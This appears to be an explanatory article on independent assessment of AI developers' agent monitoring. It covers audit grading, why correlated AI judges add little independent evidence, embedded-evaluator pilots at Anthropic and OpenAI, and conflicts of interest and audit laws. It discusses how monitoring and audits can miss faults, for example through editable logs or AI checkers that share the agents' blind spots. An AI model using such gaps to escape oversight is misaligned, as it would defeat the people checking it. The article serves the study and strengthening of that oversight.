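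An assessment's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. Suppose a regulator appoints and pays an auditor (3), who repeats every important check by hand (3) but has only logs that the developer could have edited (1). The assessment gets a 1, because even a careful and honest auditor will reach a false conclusion from false logs. Averaging the scores would give 2.3 and hide the problem. But an assessment that scores 1 on every scale also gets a 1 overall, so an assessor should publish all three scores.

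On a strict reading, the two monitoring reviews probably score no more than 1, because the reviewers relied on code, documents and records that the developers kept. That seems harsh, since a reviewer inside the company can plant test cases in the live monitor and observe the results, which produces evidence that the developer did not write. Ghanem and Al-Bander deliberately exclude the amount of access from their grades, on the grounds that seeing more of a record doesn't make it harder to forge. They also warn that a high grade doesn't make up for asking the wrong questions in an audit.

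### Why nine AI judges can count as two

The scale for shared components has some mathematics behind it. Suppose an agent overlooks 20% of its own faults, and an AI assessor also overlooks 20%. If *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share of faults that both overlook is

0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8

If a developer and an outside assessor each miss 20% of faults, the share that both miss depends on *r*, the correlation between their misses. That share is 4% if their misses are unrelated (*r* = 0), 11% if *r* is 0.44, and 20% if *r* is 1, in which case the assessor finds no faults that the developer missed.

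More assessors help less than their number suggests. When every pair has correlation *r*, a panel of *n* assessors is worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For nine AI judges with a correlation of 0.44, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 9 / 4.52, which is about 2. A hundred such judges would count as 2.2, and no panel of any size could exceed 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, so hiring models from several companies does not solve the problem. If a shop announced that nine AI judges had cleared a disputed conversation, a reader should give that about as much weight as the agreement of two unrelated judges.

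A person who repeats the check shares none of the agent's software, but people still tend to fail on the same hard cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a software engineering experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently from the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance.

Outside assessors can also reintroduce shared components by using AI, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. If an assessor uses a developer's model to read the logs of that developer's agents, the model may have the same blind spots as the agents. An assessor's report should therefore name the models used in writing it.

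Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a real audit team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would surface 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The figure follows from values they chose, including a common-cause share of 0.90 for an AI auditor from the agent's own model family and a 0.6 probability that the internal team reports what it finds. Their further result, that such an audit would surface nothing in half the classes of fault, doesn't depend on those two values, but it also comes from their model rather than from observed audits. The calculation is useful for comparing ways to set up an audit, but a company would be misusing the 5.9% figure if it quoted it as the detection rate of real audits.

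### What "employee-like access" has meant so far

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to such assessments in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for embedding outside evaluators. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the monitors cover every deployment, and an outsider who can only send prompts cannot see those controls.

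Working on site can also protect the developer's secrets. At OpenAI, Rein and Kaufman had an escort and used company devices that never left the premises. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The first large arrangements followed in the autumn. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received office space, company hardware, and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of their pilots. The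 table compares these with the proposal from GovAI, where Charnock and several colleagues work.

| | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI's proposal | Continuous, and equal to that of internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers; the developer must explain any refusal | A detailed report at least every quarter; narrow redactions; the assessors state whether redactions affect their conclusions |
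| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No prior approval; limited redactions, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
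| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected evaluations | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms for METR come closest to GovAI's proposal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but receive less information. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

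OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work but argues that the programme does not meet the pledge. METR has more freedom at OpenAI than the table's two OpenAI pilots might suggest, because it can set its own priorities in looking for misaligned behaviour, though only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment of its monitoring, and refers readers to a proposal that METR published in October. That assessment could finally check the fixes from the summer.

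The sharpest complaints are about conversations with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

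Restrictions like these undercut the best argument for self-assessment, which is that insiders know the most. An assessor can learn a great deal from an engineer who mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off last weekend, but that engineer is unlikely to speak up if the company chose the participants and will hear about the conversation. Events in October probably made staff more cautious. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, says that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

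Another rule lets Apollo publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has some merit, since a casual remark can be mistaken. But it gives the assessed company a say over the evidence, and a finding about last weekend's monitor might depend on a log that Apollo isn't allowed to see. Apollo's one protection is that it can report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm a statement and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

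Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted more control than they ended up with. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the sources' account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserves the right to approve reports. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts.

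Companies have legitimate concerns about trade secrets and legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Among the remedies they list is an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the assessors published their findings. This would do more harm than good, because companies would be most tempted to withdraw after the worst results, and the published assessments would then make the industry look safer than it is.

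Terms also have to cover what happens when the two sides disagree. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. GovAI recommends a similar route, through a named senior employee to the board or another oversight body. It adds that, as the practice matures, serious concerns should go to a government body if all else fails. OpenAI's procedure has no such step, so a serious finding about an internal-only model, which Transluce can't publish, could go no further than the committee.

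### Who pays, and who gets invited back

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation and conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business.

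The objection is strong. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could probably lose Anthropic as a client without much trouble. But a firm that doesn't depend on a client can still want to keep its business, and Accenture might lose the joint venture as well as the evaluation contract if it wrote a harsh report on Anthropic's agents. In Accenture's favour, the work needs many qualified people and few organisations have them. That would justify employing Accenture to run tests while someone without the commercial tie interprets the results.

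Refusing payment makes outside assessors less dependent on developers, but they still need developers to give them access. METR accepts no compensation from developers and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it can financially afford to lose their goodwill. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) illustrates the remaining pressure with an invented evaluator who worries that a less than glowing report would mean no job offer and no further invitations. METR admitted to a mild version of this pressure when it described how it edited its Hugging Face report.

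Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, the minimum conditions for outside evaluations set by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe the conditions of its pilot. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the standard lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Tighter rules could close those gaps. Apollo Research already excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But disclosure rules cannot address assessors' hope of future access, because the developer decides whom to invite.

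Goodfire is an embedded assessor, but it will work chiefly for OpenAI's staff rather than the public. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training, and it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but OpenAI shouldn't count it as outside scrutiny in the same sense as METR's assessment.

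### Promises and audit laws

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes METR seem more independent than it is. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, whereas banks don't choose their examiners, and examiners don't need a bank's goodwill to come back the next year. American law also bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it.

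In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. OpenAI presents its November pilots as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI left out Altman's earlier and more demanding promise of employee-like access, and he suspects a retreat. If he is right, OpenAI now judges itself by a loose promise that six companies share instead of the stricter one it made alone.

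The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models goes somewhat further. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators carry out model evaluations. The code binds only the companies that signed it, and a model evaluation need not examine how a developer monitors its internal agents.

Illinois has gone furthest towards a general duty. Its 2026 law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with one section of the law. That section also requires them to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Because the developer hires the auditor, the audit would score 2 at best on Ghanem and Al-Bander's first scale. An auditor could presumably confirm that a company had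 published the required framework without finding out whether its agents behave safely.

Yearly audits are also poorly suited to agents. OpenAI was rebuilding its monitoring during the three weeks that Rein and Kaufman spent examining it, and an annual report on such a system could be out of date before anyone read it. GovAI proposes continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. No law described here requires this, so for now it depends on which developers continue to give outside assessors access.
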